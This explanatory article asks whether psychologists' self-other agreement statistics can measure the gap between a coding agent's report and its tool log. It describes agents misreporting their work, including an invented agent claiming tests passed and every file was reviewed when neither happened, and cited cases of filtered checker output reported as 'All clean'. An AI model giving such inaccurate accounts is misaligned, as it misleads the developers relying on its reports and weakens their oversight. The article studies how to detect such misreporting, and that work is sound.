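# Can the gap between what an AI agent says it did and what its log shows be measured as psychologists measure self-other agreement?

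## The agent's report, the log and the question of comparing them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps by calling tools such as file readers, editors and command lines. The model writes a report telling the user what it did and achieved, and the software around it keeps a log as the work goes on. The report and the log do not always match, and in 2026 several research groups set out to measure how much they differ. Psychologists have dealt with a similar problem for decades, since people's descriptions of their own behaviour often differ from what colleagues saw or what records show. There are established measures for this gap in people, but whether those measures also work for agents is an open question.

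### An invented task, from request to report

Suppose a developer maintains the software for a small online shop, and a bug applies the voucher discount twice when customers change the quantity of an item at checkout. The developer asks a coding agent to fix the bug, review every file in the payments folder for the same mistake, and make sure the tests pass (tests are small programs that check whether the main program behaves as it should). The developer then goes to lunch while the agent works.

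A language model only produces text, so to open a file it has to write a request in a format that other software can parse. That software, the harness (some authors call it the scaffold), executes the request, records it and passes the result back. A request together with its result is a tool call. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of the available tools. The model outputs either a tool request or a final message. The harness runs any tool request, appends the result to the model's input and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model outputs a final message to the user.

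In the voucher task the agent makes six tool calls before it writes that final message. The log looks like this:

| | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the payments folder | The names of nine files |
| 2 | Open checkout.py | The full text of the file |
| 3 | Search the folder for "apply_voucher" | Matching lines from checkout.py, refunds.py and invoices.py |
| 4 | Open refunds.py | The full text of the file |
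| 5 | Edit checkout.py so that it clears the old discount first | Edit saved |
| 6 | Search the tests folder for "voucher" | Four matching lines from one test file |

The agent then reports: "I fixed the double discount in checkout.py. I also read refunds.py, which handles vouchers correctly. I reviewed every file in the payments folder and found no other case. All tests pass."

The agent ran no tests; its sixth call only searched the test files for a word. This example is invented, but it resembles a real case in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, in which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared reports with logs from thousands of real coding sessions. In that case, the agent reported "All tests pass", but its log contained twelve actions, and every command it executed was a text search over test files.

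The context is the text that the model can read at a given moment. The harness keeps appending results to it, so at the end of a short task it usually contains the whole log. The agent in the example could therefore read all six tool calls when it wrote that the tests passed. On a long task, the context may not contain the whole log, because it has a maximum size. Bolin explains that once a conversation grows past a threshold, Codex replaces it with a smaller set of items that represents the original. The agent may then be reporting on early work that it can no longer read in full.

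"Log" also needs a definition, since studies differ in what they keep. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "transcript" for the complete record of a run, including the model's messages, reasoning and tool calls. The session logs that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected from volunteer developers for *SWE-chat* also include the users' prompts and the agents' replies. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) sort the parts of such a record by the component that produced them. This matters for any comparison because the model writes the messages and reasoning, so checking a report against them is partly checking the agent's words against more of its own words. From here on, "log" means only the tool calls the agent requested and the results that came back.

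### Actions, outcomes and scope

The voucher report makes different kinds of claim. An action claim is about a particular thing the agent did, such as editing checkout.py or reading refunds.py. An outcome claim is about the state of the world afterwards, for instance that the bug is gone. A scope claim is about how much of the work the agent covered, as in "I reviewed every file". When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model extract some 20,000 claims from real reports, about 63% concerned actions, 32% outcomes, and 5% things the agent had not done. They did not classify scope claims separately.

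Action claims are the ones a log can settle by itself, because the harness writes an entry for each call. Calls 4 and 5 confirm that the agent read refunds.py and edited checkout.py. A claim not to have done something, such as "I did not touch the database settings", holds if no entry shows the agent doing it. The order of entries also matters. In one case from *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. These checks are reliable only if the log is complete, and ensuring that takes some work. Agents can hand parts of a task to subagents, and Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, had to gather the subagents' separately stored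 records before they could tell which files an agent had read.

The log can also be used to check claims about scope by counting files, but someone must first decide which files count. The payments folder has nine files. The full text of two reached the model, and the search brought up a line from a third. Smyth and colleagues, whose benchmark consists of file-review tasks, chose a lenient rule that counts a file as touched if at least one line that occurs in no other file reached the model. By that rule the voucher agent touched at most three files, and if only whole files count, it read two. Its claim of "every file" is false under either rule. An agent that had opened the first ten lines of all nine files would satisfy the lenient rule, but whether it had "reviewed" them would depend on what the developer meant by the word, which is not in the log.

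The log most often falls short on claims about outcomes. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends by telling a customer that a flight has been booked, when the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. If the agent looked in the database itself, the log contains the answer, provided the check tested what the agent claimed. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected real cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the error. In many of them, the agent had really done the work and run the checks. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to a different branch from the one the user's pull request tracked, so the pull request did not include the work. Another announced that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based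 on a health check of the previous version. In a third case, a plugin passed a start-up test against a stand-in for the real service, and the agent assured the user that it would start without hanging, but it hung as soon as the user tried it.

"All tests pass" makes two claims. It implies that the agent ran the tests, which the log in the voucher task shows it did not. It also asserts that the tests succeed on the current code, and the log contains no evidence about that. If the developer came back from lunch, ran the tests and saw them all pass, the second claim would be true, but the report would still have been misleading because it presented a lucky guess as a finding. When they annotate reports, Yang and colleagues separate claims that conflict with the evidence from claims that go beyond it, and a claim of the second kind may be true.

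An overclaim is a statement in the report that the agent did work which the log shows it did not do. Smyth and colleagues use a similar definition, which does not depend on whether the agent meant to mislead or whether the delivered code is good. The sentence about reviewing every file is an overclaim, and so is the implied test run. If the agent had left out that sentence and not mentioned that it had not reviewed six of the nine files, the result would be an undisclosed gap, which is unfinished work that the report neither admits nor falsely claims as done.

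### Why the report carries so much weight

A developer who read the log of these six tool calls would see within a minute that no test had run. But in the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the median was 59 actions, against a median of four claims in the report. Baumann and colleagues found that about one turn in a thousand lasts close to an hour or more, and that in 41% of sessions the agent wrote practically all the code that the developer went on to commit. People delegate so that they don't have to follow every step, and they would lose much of that benefit if they had to read the log line by line.

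Small studies suggest that developers pay little attention to what an agent does while it works. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as did the authors. These developers rarely watched an agent at work, and the few who looked at action logs or reasoning mostly skimmed them. Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, observed four engineers using a coding agent. All four paid close attention while the agent was planning. Once it began to execute, two looked away from the screen, and a third made the remark quoted in the title. Afterwards, none of the four could say how many functions the finished script contained. Part of the reason is that logs in their usual form are hard to read. In three user studies, Grunde-McLaughlin,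 Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found plain action traces cumbersome for checking an agent's work.

Some developers review code very carefully, and one whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed reads and approves every line. But this is a review of the product, and a developer can read all of checkout.py without learning whether anyone ran the tests. Others in the same study treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was right, and one described having the agent run the tests and show the results because results are easier to review than code. If a developer who works this way accepts the agent's word for the results, a false "all tests pass" removes their main remaining check.

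The reader of an agent's report is sometimes another agent. Yang and colleagues point out that when work spans several sessions, an agent resuming it relies on records of the earlier sessions, so a false statement can carry over into later work with nobody there to question it. Among the false or unsupported claims that users caught, correction took a median of three further messages from the user and between five and six minutes of recorded agent time, and a tenth of the cases took more than half an hour.

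Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich note that older research on trust in automation assumed a designer had decided what the operator would see, on a display or in an explanation. But an agent's report comes from the same process whose behaviour it describes. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) uses the term "substitution" for one form of this risk, in which the system that acted may also generate the explanation, the validation and the statement of confidence that justify its action.

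### Self-other agreement and three views of the comparison

People also report on their own work when they assess themselves on the job. Psychologists use the term self-other agreement for how closely a person's ratings of themselves match other people's ratings of them. Typically, an employee and a supervisor fill in the same form about the employee's past year, and a researcher compares the two. There are four possible patterns. Both may rate the work as good, both may rate it as poor, or the employee may overestimate or underestimate it relative to the supervisor. *Beyond emotional intelligence ability* applies these patterns to supervisors who rate themselves and the subordinates who rate them. Heidemeier and Moser (2009), in *Self-other agreement in job performance ratings*, pooled studies with nearly 38,000 participants and found that employees' and supervisors' ratings agreed only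 modestly, and that in Western samples employees rated themselves more generously than their supervisors did.

As in the voucher task, where the employee described their own work, the agent gives an account of what it did, and a second source covers the same work. It is less clear that anything takes the supervisor's place. A supervisor forms an opinion, and can be mistaken or hold a grudge. The log is a list of calls and results, and somebody has to read it before there is a judgement to compare with the agent's.

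There are three views on whether the gap between an agent's report and its log can be measured as psychologists measure self-other agreement. The first is that the report and log are like two ratings of the same work, so the psychologists' measures carry over with some adjustment. The second is that the log is a record for checking facts, so any conflict between the two is an error in the report rather than a difference of opinion. The third is that the log is not independent of the agent, which chose the actions in it and could often read them while writing the report. A match between the two, on this view, proves less than it appears to.

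The division into these views is for clarity. They are not organised schools, and the same evidence can support more than one of them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich stress that the harness records the log and the agent does not compose it, which supports the fact-checkers' view. But an agent can still influence what the harness records. In one of the cases that Yang and colleagues examined, the agent ran a code-checking tool with a filter it had chosen, which kept only the lines containing the word "Checked". The harness accurately recorded the filtered output, which showed only that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error.

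## How psychologists measure the gap between self-report and observation

Whether psychologists' measures work for agents depends on what each one calculates and assumes. Almost all of them start from pairs of numbers, X and Y. X is what people report about themselves, and Y is the criterion, the measure that a researcher takes as the standard of truth. Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003), in *The Over-Claiming Technique*, distinguish operational criteria, such as a test score, a school grade or behaviour on videotape, from social consensus, the average rating by informed observers. A log is closer to an operational criterion such as videotape, while a supervisor's opinion is closer to social consensus.

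### Correlation and average error

Suppose two teams of five clerks answer the phone for a mail-order company. At the end of the day, each clerk estimates how many calls they took, and the phone system records the true count.

| Calls counted (Y) | Team A's estimates (X) | Team B's estimates (X) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 30 | 40 | 35 |
| 40 | 50 | 30 |
| 50 | 60 | 35 |
| 60 | 70 | 50 |

Mean-level bias is the average amount by which the reports exceed the criterion:

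$$\bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - y_i)$$

Here $n$ is the number of people, $x_i$ is person $i$'s report, and $y_i$ is that person's score on the criterion. The bias is +10 calls for Team A and zero for Team B.

Correlational agreement is whether people who report more also did more. The usual measure is Pearson's correlation coefficient:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

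where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages of the reports and of the criterion. It runs from −1 to 1. Team A scores exactly 1, because every clerk is wrong by the same ten calls. Team B scores 0. Its average is perfect, but the clerk who took 20 calls and the clerk who took 60 both reported 50.

Neither $r$ nor bias can be inferred from the other. The formula for $r$ subtracts the average from each set of scores, so an error that everyone shares drops out. The formula for bias adds up the errors, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Which measure matters depends on the purpose. An employer giving a bonus to the busiest clerk could use Team A's estimates, while one who only needs the day's total would do better with Team B's.

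Church et al. (2006) make a similar point about cultures. Self-ratings may agree well with peers' ratings within each culture, even if people in one culture rate themselves more generously than people in another. Heidemeier and Moser's findings of modest agreement with supervisors and generous self-ratings are separate for the same reason.

### Kappa, concordance and limits of agreement

Many questions about work have yes-or-no answers, such as whether an employee finished a safety course. The share of cases in which employee and supervisor give the same answer can be high for a trivial reason. If nearly everyone finished, two people who said yes without checking would agree most of the time. Cohen introduced a correction for this in 1960, as Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999) recount in *Beyond kappa*:

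$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching answers, and $p_e$ is the share that would match by chance if the two sides answered independently, each with its own overall rate of yes answers. If employees say yes at rate $p_X$ and supervisors at rate $p_Y$, then $p_e = p_X p_Y + (1-p_X)(1-p_Y)$. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

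Take two invented companies with 100 employees each:

| | Company 1 | Company 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both say the employee finished | 80 | 45 |
| Only the employee says so | 10 | 10 |
| Only the supervisor says so | 5 | 5 |
| Both say the employee did not finish | 5 | 40 |
| Matching answers ($p_o$) | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Expected by chance ($p_e$) | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.32 | 0.70 |

The two companies have the same disagreements, but kappa is more than twice as high where about half the staff finished, because chance accounts for much less of the agreement there. Kappa also doesn't measure the direction of the disagreements. It would stay the same if the 10 and the 5 changed places, although employees would then be understating what they had done. The rates of yes answers do show the direction. At Company 1, 90% of employees say they finished, while supervisors say 85% did.

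For quantities, Lin (1989), in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility*, proposed a coefficient that takes account of both correlation and average error. On a graph of reports against the criterion, perfect agreement puts every point on the 45-degree line through the origin. Pearson's $r$ equals 1 when the points lie on any rising straight line, but Lin's coefficient does so only on that one. NCSS's *Lin's Concordance Correlation Coefficient*, a page of documentation for statistics software, gives the sample version:

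$$\hat\rho_c = \frac{2S_{XY}}{(\bar x-\bar y)^2 + S_X^2 + S_Y^2}$$

$S_X^2$ and $S_Y^2$ are the variances of the reports and of the criterion (the average squared distance from the mean), and $S_{XY}$ is their covariance (the average product of the two distances). For Team A, both variances and the covariance are 200 and the squared difference between the averages is 100, so its coefficient is 400/500, or 0.8. Team B's coefficient is 0.

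VSNi, which makes the statistics package Genstat, writes the same coefficient as $r \times C_b$, where

$$C_b = \frac{2}{v + 1/v + u^2}$$

Here $v$ is the ratio of the two standard deviations (the square roots of the variances), and $u$ is the difference between the averages divided by the square root of the product of the standard deviations. The correlation $r$ measures how well the reports track the criterion, and $C_b$ lowers the coefficient when the reports differ from the criterion in average or spread. Team A's correlation is 1, but its $C_b$ is a fifth below 1. If its clerks had doubled their counts instead of adding ten, $r$ would still be 1, but Lin's coefficient would fall to 0.31.

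The intraclass correlation is a common alternative that also handles more than two ratings of each person. StatsDirect's *Agreement of Continuous Measurements* gives its simplest form:

$$r_I = \frac{MS_B - MS_W}{MS_B + (k-1)MS_W}$$

Each person has $k$ ratings. $MS_B$ measures how much people's average scores differ, and $MS_W$ measures how much the ratings of the same person differ. Team A's values are 500 and 50, which gives 0.82, close to Lin's coefficient. This version treats the ratings of one person as interchangeable, so swapping a self-report with its criterion does not change the coefficient.

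An employer who learns that the coefficient is 0.8 still does not know how many calls an estimate might be out by. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, gave an answer in the original units. They had 17 people blow into two meters, one large and one small, that measure how fast a person can breathe out. The readings correlated at 0.94. The average difference was only 2.1 litres per minute, but the differences had a standard deviation of 38.8. If differences follow the normal bell curve, about 95% of them fall within what Bland and Altman call the limits of agreement:

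$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,s$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences. With 1.96 rounded to 2, the limits were −79.7 and +75.5 litres per minute. Bland and Altman judged this unacceptable for clinical use, despite the high correlation. How wide the limits may be is a matter of judgement, and they advise settling it before collecting the data.

Team A's differences are all the same, so the employer can subtract ten from every estimate to get the true count. Correcting the average doesn't help with Team B, whose limits are about −37 and +37 calls when its busiest clerk took 60. These limits are rough because the team has only five clerks.

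Errors often grow with the amount measured, so someone who took 200 calls may well miscount by more than someone who took 20. Bland and Altman therefore plot each difference against the mean of the two measurements. If the spread widens as the mean grows, they take logarithms of the measurements, which turns the limits of agreement into ratios. In their example from heart scans, one measurement was between 0.80 and 1.27 times the other in about 95% of cases.

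They also recommend taking each measurement twice, because two methods cannot agree well if either gives inconsistent results. When the same people blew into the small meter a second time, 95% of the repeat readings should have fallen within about 56 litres per minute of the first, which means that much of the disagreement between the meters was noise. The equivalent for self-reports is to ask the same person again. Brousseau et al. (2026) point out that repeated measurements complicate the analysis, and statisticians have adapted the limits of agreement to allow for the correlation between them.

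Bland and Altman designed their method for comparing two instruments when neither gives the true value. They distinguish this from calibration, in which someone tests an instrument on known quantities or against a highly accurate measurement. Much of the disagreement about agents is over which situation applies. Comparing an agent's report with its log fits Bland and Altman's method if both are treated as ratings, but it is calibration if the log accurately records what the agent did.

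### Difference scores as predictors

Researchers often want to use the gap to predict something else, such as whether managers who overrate themselves have less satisfied staff. The obvious method is to subtract the staff's rating of each manager from the manager's self-rating and see whether the result goes with satisfaction. Edwards (2007), in *Polynomial Regression and Response Surface Methodology*, explains what is wrong with this. He writes about the fit between people and jobs, but the algebra is the same. With Z as the outcome, the difference score gives the equation

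$$Z = b_0 + b_1(X - Y) + e$$

where $b_0$ is a constant, $b_1$ is the effect of the difference, and $e$ is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. Multiplying out the bracket gives

$$Z = b_0 + b_1X - b_1Y + e$$

Regressing an outcome on the difference score is the same as regressing it on both ratings while requiring their effects to be equally large and opposite in sign. The researcher assumes this restriction holds without testing it.

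The restriction can produce a false finding. Suppose satisfaction depends entirely on how good the manager is, that the staff's ratings measure this perfectly, and that managers' self-ratings are random numbers with the same spread. The difference $X - Y$ will still correlate with satisfaction at about −0.71, because it includes Y, the staff's rating. The researcher would conclude that managers who overrate themselves make their staff less satisfied, even though self-ratings are unrelated to satisfaction.

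Subtraction also discards the level of the ratings. A manager who gives herself 6 and gets 5 from her staff has the same difference score as one who gives herself 2 and gets 1. The difference can also be mostly noise, because subtraction removes what the two ratings share and keeps the errors of both. If the two ratings have equal variances, each has reliability $q$ (the share of its variance that is not measurement error), and they correlate at $r$, then the reliability of the difference is $(q-r)/(1-r)$. Two ratings with a reliability of 0.8 that correlate at 0.6 produce a difference with a reliability of only 0.5. Psychologists dispute how serious this problem is, and Paulhus and colleagues describe it as controversial. Some researchers prefer to predict the self-rating from the criterion and use the part the prediction leaves unexplained, but this does not settle the dispute about reliability.

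Edwards's solution is to enter X and Y separately, let each have its own effect, and test whether the restriction holds. Usually it does not. For the idea that accuracy itself is best, so that the outcome suffers when people either overrate or underrate themselves, he uses a quadratic equation:

$$Z = b_0 + b_1X + b_2Y + b_3X^2 + b_4XY + b_5Y^2 + e$$

A squared difference score is the special case in which $b_1$ and $b_2$ are zero, $b_3$ equals $b_5$, and $b_4$ equals $-2b_3$. Researchers can test each of these constraints against the data.

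Five coefficients are hard to interpret one by one, so researchers draw the equation as a surface. X and Y form the floor of the graph, and the predicted outcome is the height above it. If 0 is the midpoint of both rating scales, researchers can answer most questions about self-ratings by looking at the surface above two diagonal lines across the floor.

| Line | Slope at the midpoint | Curvature | What it reveals |
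|---|---|---|---|
| $X = Y$, where both ratings agree | $b_1+b_2$ | $b_3+b_4+b_5$ | Whether the outcome differs between people whom both sides rate high and people whom both rate low |
| $X = -Y$, where they diverge | $b_1-b_2$ | $b_3-b_4+b_5$ | Whether the outcome falls as the ratings move apart, and whether the direction matters |

Edwards's example uses 358 job seekers who rated how much variety a job offered (X), how much they wanted (Y) and how satisfied they would be with it. The curvature along the line of disagreement was −0.546, so satisfaction fell when the job was far from what they wanted. But the slope at the midpoint of that line was +0.432, so satisfaction peaked at somewhat more variety than people wanted. The slope along the line of agreement was +0.196, so satisfaction was higher when people wanted and were offered a lot of variety than when they wanted and were offered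 little. A squared difference score would have hidden both results, because it forces the peak to lie exactly where X equals Y and keeps the outcome constant along that line.

Shanock, Baran and colleagues (2010), in *Polynomial Regression with Response Surface Analysis*, note that the method has become popular in research on the discrepancy between self-ratings and observers' ratings. It can also compare self-estimates with test results. The Change Lab's tutorial, *Foundations of Response Surface Analysis for Congruence Hypothesis* (2025), reproduces a surface that predicts well-being from people's actual vocabulary and their own estimate of it. The method always needs a third variable to predict. The surface shows how the gap between the two measures relates to that variable, but researchers still need bias and limits of agreement to measure the size of the gap.

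### Separating the rater from the person rated

A rating depends partly on who gives it. A lenient supervisor gives everyone high marks, so employees will look modest when their self-ratings are compared with those marks. Two lines of work try to separate the rater's influence on a rating from that of the person being rated.

Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, examined studies in which one person guesses how others will answer a questionnaire about themselves. Researchers scored the guesses by their total distance from the real answers and called the result empathy. Cronbach showed that this total combines four components.

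An invented supervisor rates two employees, Ana and Ben, on punctuality and accuracy, and a criterion on the same scale shows how far out each rating is:

| Error in the rating | Punctuality | Accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| Ben | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Average | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Cronbach calls the overall average error of +1 elevation: the supervisor rates people higher on average than the facts warrant. Differential elevation is the error about particular people. The supervisor's ratings of Ana are one point more generous than the supervisor's average, and those of Ben one point less. Stereotype accuracy measures whether the supervisor knows which qualities are common in the group. The average error here is the same for both items, so there is no error of this kind. Differential accuracy measures whether the supervisor knows who is better at what. After the other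 errors are removed, each of the four ratings is still off by one point. The mean squared error is 3, the sum of 1 for elevation, 1 for differential elevation, 0 for stereotype accuracy and 1 for differential accuracy.

Someone can therefore get a good total without knowing anything about the individuals. Cronbach cites a study by Lorge and Diamond in which judges estimated what proportion of people would pass each item of an ability test. The best judges' estimates correlated with the true proportions at 0.73, and the poorest judges' at 0.56. After the researchers told the judges how difficult a few items were, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.73. The poorest judges had mostly lacked a point of reference. Similarly, an agent's report could match much of its log by describing what agents usually do on tasks of that kind.

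Cronbach also worked out that a judge with poor information makes smaller errors by rating people as nearly alike. Distinguishing between them on weak evidence adds error, even when the distinctions are better than chance. A low total error may therefore reflect cautious ratings rather than insight into how people differ.

The social relations model, which Kenny (2020) explains in *The Atomic Structure of Interpersonal Perception*, applies a similar division to groups whose members all rate one another. The rating that person $i$ gives person $j$ is a sum:

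$$x_{ij} = M + P_i + T_j + R_{ij}$$

$M$ is the average of all ratings in the group. $P_i$ is the perceiver effect, which is how much higher or lower person $i$ rates people in general, compared with the average. $T_j$ is the target effect, which is how much higher or lower than average the group rates person $j$. $R_{ij}$ is the relationship effect, which is what remains of person $i$'s rating of person $j$ after subtracting the other three terms. It reflects how person $i$ sees person $j$ in particular, but if there is only one rating per pair, it also contains measurement error.

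In the model, "rating yourself too highly" can mean two things, a distinction Kenny takes from a 2004 analysis by Kwan and colleagues. Kim may think she is more intelligent than she thinks other people are, or she may think she is more intelligent than other people think she is. Suppose the group average is 5, Kim gives her colleagues an average of 7, they give her an average of 6, and she gives herself 8. She overrates herself by either definition, by one point on the first and two on the second. But she rates her colleagues two points above the group average (her perceiver effect), and they rate her one point above it (her target effect). Adding both effects to the group average gives exactly 8, so she shows no special favour to herself. Kwan and colleagues argue that a proper measure has to remove both effects.

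A target effect measures only reputation, so if the whole group is wrong about Kim, the model will record the group's error as her standing. Separating the effects also takes many ratings, because each rater has to judge several people and several raters have to judge each person. Workplace surveys are often not set up this way. *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* (Hoffman, Lance and colleagues, 2010) reports earlier estimates that 58% to 72% of the variance in such surveys comes from the individual rater, meaning that one rater's scores rise and fall together without matching anyone else's. Unless the same rater judges several employees, researchers can't tell how much of this variance is general leniency and how much is the rater's view of a particular employee. The same problem arises with an agent that reports only on itself.

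### The over-claiming technique

The measures so far need a criterion for every answer, and collecting one takes a lot of work. Paulhus and colleagues developed a method that needs only a questionnaire. They ask people how familiar they are with names, events, books, scientific terms and products, some of which do not exist. The main version has 150 items in ten categories, each with 12 real items and three invented ones, called "foils". People rate each item from 0 (never heard of it) to 6 (know it very well). Any claim to know a foil is false, no matter who makes it. Phillips and Clancy had already used the idea in a 1972 consumer survey, but all their items were invented.

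The real items matter because someone who exaggerates will do so about those too. Paulhus and colleagues score the answers with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to say yes. A claim to know a real item is a hit, and a claim to know a foil is a false alarm. If $H$ is the share of real items that a person claims and $F$ is the share of foils, the standard formulas are

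$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

where $z$ converts a share into the point on the standard bell curve with that share of the area below it. The accuracy index $d'$ is higher for people who can tell real items from invented ones. The bias index $c$ is how strong the feeling of familiarity has to be before a person claims to know something. Paulhus and colleagues reverse its sign so that high scores mean more claiming.

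Suppose one person claims 96 of the 120 real items and 6 of the 30 foils, and another claims 114 real items and 15 foils. Their values of $d'$ are almost the same, 1.68 and 1.64, although a plain count of real items would make the second person look more knowledgeable. The reversed bias index is 0 for the first person and 0.82 for the second.

In a preliminary study of 44 students, accuracy correlated at 0.48 with an IQ test, and bias correlated at 0.40 with how knowledgeable the students thought they were. Both scores were fairly stable over eight weeks. In later studies, the bias index remained valid even when the researchers warned people about the foils or asked them to make a good impression. Paulhus and Harms (2004), in *Measuring cognitive ability with the overclaiming technique*, again found that accuracy correlated with scores on standard IQ tests.

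*Vocabulary overclaiming* raises two objections to the technique. People will falsely claim to know more foils if the foils resemble real items, so the scores depend on which foils the researcher chose. People who claim to know a real item also may not know it, since the technique doesn't test their knowledge. The study therefore added an objective vocabulary test, which improves the measure but requires some of the effort that the technique was meant to avoid.

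Psychologists' "over-claiming" is narrower than an agent's "overclaim". It is a tendency to claim knowledge of things that do not exist, which researchers infer from many answers to a fixed list. An agent's overclaim is a single statement about its work that is false because of what the agent did on that occasion. The agent in the voucher task could have read all nine files. It also chose what to mention, so there is no list of items from which to calculate $H$ and $F$. Smyth and colleagues do plant defects in the files that their agents review, but these defects are real and show whether a review missed something important. A closer copy of the psychologists' technique would give the agent a list of files, including some that do not exist, and ask which ones it had read.

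### What the measures assume

All comparisons of self-reports with observations assume that both refer to the same behaviour. Bland and Altman describe a study by Oldham and colleagues in which two breathing meters correlated at 0.992. When the researchers connected the meters so that both measured the same breath, the correlation rose to 0.996. In workplaces, the difference in what is being measured is much larger. An employee may be rating a year of work and the supervisor only the part done in meetings, so their ratings can differ without either being wrong.

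Bias, limits of agreement and Lin's coefficient also require both measures to be on the same scale. Subtracting a test score of 31 from a self-rating of 6 gives a meaningless number. Researchers often standardise both measures by expressing each score as the number of standard deviations it falls from that measure's average. This makes the scores comparable for some purposes, but it sets both averages to zero, which removes any mean-level bias. Researchers can then tell who overestimates more than others do, but not whether people overestimate in general.

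Correlations, including the intraclass kind, depend on how much the people rated differ from one another. In Bland and Altman's data, $r$ was 0.94 for the whole group, but 0.88 among people with readings below 500 litres per minute and 0.90 among those above. It was lower in both halves because the readings in each varied less, not because the meters were worse. Lin's coefficient has the same weakness, and kappa has a version of it, as the two companies showed. If every clerk took exactly 40 calls, $r$ would be undefined, but bias and limits of agreement would still be easy to calculate.

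The assumption that is hardest to check is that the errors are independent, meaning that X and Y do not tend to go wrong together. Suppose each is the sum of the true amount $\theta$ and an error, so that $X = \theta + e_X$ and $Y = \theta + e_Y$. If the errors have nothing to do with the true amount, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y) = \mathrm{Var}(\theta) + \mathrm{Cov}(e_X,e_Y)$$

$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y) = \mathrm{Var}(e_X) + \mathrm{Var}(e_Y) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(e_X,e_Y)$$

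where Var is variance and Cov is covariance. With independent errors the last term in each line is zero. If the errors go together, the covariance rises and the differences shrink, so the correlation is higher and the limits of agreement are narrower than the accuracy of the two sources warrants. An error that both sources share completely disappears from $X - Y$, and no statistic calculated from X and Y alone can bring it back.

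People who rate one another at work make errors that are not fully independent. Hoffman and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Conway and Huffcutt in which ratings by two people in the same position, such as two supervisors, had an average correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.22 for people in different positions. Hoffman and colleagues attribute this to a shared perspective on the employee. We cannot tell from these correlations whether two supervisors see the same real side of someone's work or make the same mistake about it. The supervisor's rating depends more directly on the employee if the supervisor reads the employee's self-assessment first, or if the employee chooses which work the supervisor sees.

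## Where people's accounts of their own behaviour depart from the record

Most research on self-report checks people's answers against other people's opinions, but some studies check them against a record of the behaviour itself, such as a videotape, a sound recording or a log kept by a phone. Researchers who doubt an answer can then check it by counting from the record.

### A committee meeting on videotape

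In *Do People Know How They Behave?* (1998), Gosling, John and colleagues describe the nearest human parallel to checking a report against a log. They put business students into groups of six and gave each group 40 minutes to divide a fixed sum of bonus money among six candidates. Each student argued for one candidate while cameras filmed the meeting. Immediately afterwards, each student reported how often they had done 14 or 20 of the study's 34 acts, such as telling a joke or interrupting someone, on a scale from "not at all" to "more than three times". Four observers who did not know the students then went through the tapes of 88 people minute by minute, rewinding where necessary, and noted each act as it occurred.

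For the average act, two observers' counts correlated at 0.40, but a student's report correlated with one observer's count at only 0.19. Pooling the four observers gives a steadier criterion, and the reports correlated with that at 0.24. Part of the shortfall came from the observers, who could not agree on how often some acts had happened. On the 12 acts that they coded most consistently, the average correlation was 0.40, with large differences from act to act. Ten of the 12 were:

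| Act | Correlation of self-reports with observers' counts |
|---|---|
| Told a joke to lighten a tense moment | 0.72 |
| Made a humorous remark | 0.60 |
| Took charge of the meeting | 0.57 |
| Laughed out loud | 0.52 |
| Outlined steps for the group to follow | 0.45 |
| Reminded the group of the time limit | 0.41 |
| Expressed agreement with another member | 0.31 |
| Pointed out possible effects on employee morale | 0.08 |
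| Interrupted someone | 0.07 |
| Suggested giving some money to every candidate | 0.03 |

The students were best at reporting outgoing behaviour and worst at reporting acts related to getting along with others. Those who interrupted often were hardly more likely to report it than those who seldom did. The result in the table's last row, for suggesting some money for everyone, is more puzzling, because the act is concrete, does the speaker credit, and was easy for the observers to code. Gosling and colleagues suspect that people see this kind of behaviour in themselves differently than others do. They cite an earlier study of married couples, who also agreed poorly about considerate and inconsiderate acts.

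Across all 34 acts, self-reports correlated better with the observers' counts when an act was easy to observe, common or socially desirable. Reports can correlate well with the counts and still be inflated, as they were for desirable acts. To find out which acts the students inflated, the researchers predicted each act's average report from the observers' counts and compared it with the actual average. The students' reports were higher than predicted for desirable acts and hard-to-observe acts, and lower for undesirable and conspicuous ones.

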